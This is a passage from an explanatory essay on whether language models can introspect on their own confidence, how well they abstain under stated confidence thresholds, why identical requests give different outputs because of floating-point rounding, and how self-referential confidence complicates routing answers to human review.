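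*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment that is harder to explain away. Researchers trained models to make choices using random weights for different attributes, such as giving one twice the weight of another. When later asked about these weights in a separate conversation, the models gave reports that correlated with the real weights at 0.54 and 0.50. Models without this training could not guess them. But training may have stored a fact about the model's preferences that the model could recite without observing its own decisions. In the paper's own experiments, a simple classifier given only an encoding of the input did as well as the model's reports about itself.

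Reports that look like self-knowledge can also come from the text. One model seemed able to report its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the sampler picks tokens. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, later work showed that the reports followed the style of the text rather than the actual setting.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) also lists evidence for introspection. In some experiments, researchers add a pattern to a model's activations and test whether the model can detect it. In another, a model needed less training data to explain itself than a different model needed to explain it. Models may therefore have privileged access to some internal facts, but neither result shows that they can report their own probabilities.

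### Answering only above a stated confidence

A user may not need a number for the model's confidence if the model answers only when it is confident enough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposed its scoring rule with a stated threshold to encourage this. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that such an incentive does not ensure that the model can estimate its chance of being right.

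A successor to the proposal in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 short factual questions. All four abstained more often as the confidence threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they scored below zero, the score for always saying "I don't know".

The researchers also generated two answers to each question and checked whether they were consistent. At a threshold of 50%, this raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.46 to 0.55. The check crudely measures sample frequency, which is unavailable to a model during a single run.

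Models also fail to act on the confidence they state. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 100. The models kept answering when the penalty was high, and scored much worse than they would have by abstaining whenever their stated confidence was too low.

There is good evidence that internal confidence affects abstention. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* identifies a pattern of activations in Gemma 3 27B that distinguishes high confidence from low confidence. The model abstained on 7.0% of questions with this pattern added and on 66.5% with it subtracted. In a further experiment, models told to abstain when their confidence fell below a threshold abstained more as the threshold rose, but they did not follow the instruction exactly. As Moon points out in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*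 (2026), GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. It should have answered every question, because each had four options and even a blind guess has a 25% chance of being right.

Moon tested twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Some prompts contained only the threshold rule, and others added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average share of questions the models abstained on.

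| Prompt | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line had a large effect, but raising the threshold from 50% to 90% had almost none. Without the line, the higher threshold even made the models abstain slightly less. For one version, about 40% of questions received decisions that no fixed credence can explain, such as abstaining at a lower threshold and answering at a higher one.

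Moon then removed the need for self-knowledge by writing the probability into the prompt, for example "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 80%." The twelve versions averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. The task required only comparing two whole numbers, such as 80 and 90, so limits on real-number computation cannot explain this failure. Two larger models scored 0.46 and 0.31, but their decisions about their own answers still hardly changed with the threshold.

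An outside program can apply the threshold instead. Moon asked each model in a new conversation whether its answer was correct, read the next-token probability of "True", and calibrated that probability using questions with known answers. The resulting program answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. It was less reliable on unfamiliar material. When calibrated on one set of trivia questions and tested on another, it scored worse at the 75% threshold than a program that always abstains.

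Developers can also train a model to respond to thresholds. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* describes a method for this. An earlier method had failed to produce different behaviour at different thresholds. Moon trained a model on thresholds of 50% and 90%, but at 30% it answered fewer questions than at 50%. The sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" raised its share of answers at 75% from 1% to more than 93%.

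### Why identical requests can get different answers

At a temperature of zero, the sampler always picks the most probable token, so identical requests should produce identical answers, but they often don't. In 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same request 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs, according to a summary by the software vendor Morph, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026).

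The differences begin with rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 again gives 100. If it adds 0.4 + 0.4 first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

A language model can give slightly different probabilities for the same prompt. It adds up many numbers, and rounding makes the result depend on the order of addition, which can change with how many requests the server processes together. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a lab's conclusion that this is the main cause of the variation, because the number of requests varies with the server's load. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) adds that successive requests may go to different processors.

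These changes are usually tiny, but they can change which token the model chooses when the top probabilities are close, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) illustrates this with a model that picks "eggs" in one run and a token with nearly the same probability in another. The new token then becomes part of the model's input, so the rest of the answer may be completely different. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities on several kinds of processor and found that models whose probabilities are mostly near 0 or 1 are less sensitive to these effects.

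Choosing the more probable of two tokens is a threshold question, because the program has to determine whether the difference between their probabilities is above 0. The choice is discontinuous at a tie, and computable functions are continuous, so no fixed accuracy is enough for every input. Adding the same terms in two different orders is like using two names of the same number, meaning two sequences of approximations to it, and a program may answer differently for each.

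Engineers can avoid these run-to-run differences despite the continuity theorem. Once a computer has stored two probabilities, it can compare them exactly, and if they are equal it can always pick the token that comes first in its list. If engineers also fix the order of addition, every run gives the same result. Morph reports that all outputs matched when Thinking Machines Lab did this, and puts the overhead at about 34%. The theorem does apply to the stronger requirement that the program always pick the token that would be most probable without rounding. Fixing the order of addition does not guarantee this, because it makes the rounding errors the same in every run without removing them.

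### How large the errors are

The theorems rule out answering every threshold question perfectly, but they allow extremely good answers. The table compares the measured gaps with some errors caused by how programs handle numbers.

| Source of error | Size in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol's answers with a stated confidence of 90–100 | 15.6 |
| Average gap for the three best models on proof tasks | 12 to 13 |
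| GPT-5.2 at its highest confidence level on those tasks | 0.8 |
| Rounding a confidence to a whole percentage | at most 0.5 |
| Storing a probability between 0.5 and 1 in a common 16-bit format (BF16) | at most 0.2 |
| Storing it in the standard 32-bit format | at most 0.000003 |

The storage errors are for a single rounding step, and a model performs many. Still, the test that returns "above 0.4999" or "below 0.5001" needs a margin of only 0.02 percentage points, and GPT-5.6-sol's gap is 780 times as wide. If the model answered these questions under a scoring rule with a 90% threshold, it would score an average of about 0.71 points per question lower than if it abstained, a loss too large for any theorem about real numbers to explain.

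Calibration, however, is different from self-knowledge. The gaps at the top of the table show how far the models' confidence is from their accuracy, while the theorems limit what an agent can know about its own credences. A model might report its next-token probability perfectly and still be overconfident. For example, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* had to divide the scores from which GPT-4o computes its probabilities by 4.1 to make those probabilities match its accuracy. With two options, this turns a probability of 99% into about 75%.

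Song and colleagues ran experiments closer to the subject of the theorems, and they also found errors far above any theoretical limit. If a model could report widely varying probabilities to within one percentage point, the correlation between its reports and the real values would be close to 1, not 0.25. Today's models are limited by their training and by the information that reaches the text they write.

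### When the theoretical limits could matter more

Self-reference can produce large errors however precisely a system computes. ffrench-Constant and colleagues suggest that systems could use stated confidence to decide which answers need human review. Suppose a company asks a model how likely the customer is to end up with a correct answer, and sends the answer to a reviewer whenever the model states less than 90%. Reviewed answers are right 99% of the time and the others 80% of the time. Any confidence the model states will then be off by more than 9 percentage points, because stating less than 90% raises the true chance to 99%, while stating 90% or more leaves it at 80%.

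If the model reports 85%, a person reviews the answer and the correct figure is 99%, but if it reports 95%, nobody does and the correct figure is 80%. As with the liar threshold sentence, no number stays correct once the model reports it. The best choice is just below 90%, which is still wrong by slightly more than 9 points. Better training would not reduce this error, which is close in size to those researchers measure today.

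The company can avoid the problem by asking how likely the unreviewed draft is to be correct. It could also reduce the chance of review gradually as the stated confidence rises, from 100% at a confidence of 85% to zero at 95%. The model could then correctly state a confidence of about 89.8%. Both solutions require the designers to notice that the stated confidence affects the outcome, which may be difficult when several systems use one another's estimates.

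Exact ties between a model's stated confidence and a threshold are also more common than they would be if the confidence could be any number from 0 to 1, because models tend to repeat a few round numbers. In *ConfidenceBench*, many answers to the unknowable questions had a stated confidence of 25%. A rule that accepts answers "at 25% or more" would accept all of these, while one that accepts answers "above 25%" would reject them. An outside program can follow either rule exactly once someone has chosen which to use.

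Longer tasks are more likely to include near-ties. If rounding can change one token choice in 100,000, a short answer will probably be unaffected, but an agent that writes a million tokens will face about ten such choices. This could matter for an agent that runs a copy of itself to predict what it will do. The copy has the same code and input, but if it runs on a busier server, it may pick a different token at a near-tie and then act differently.
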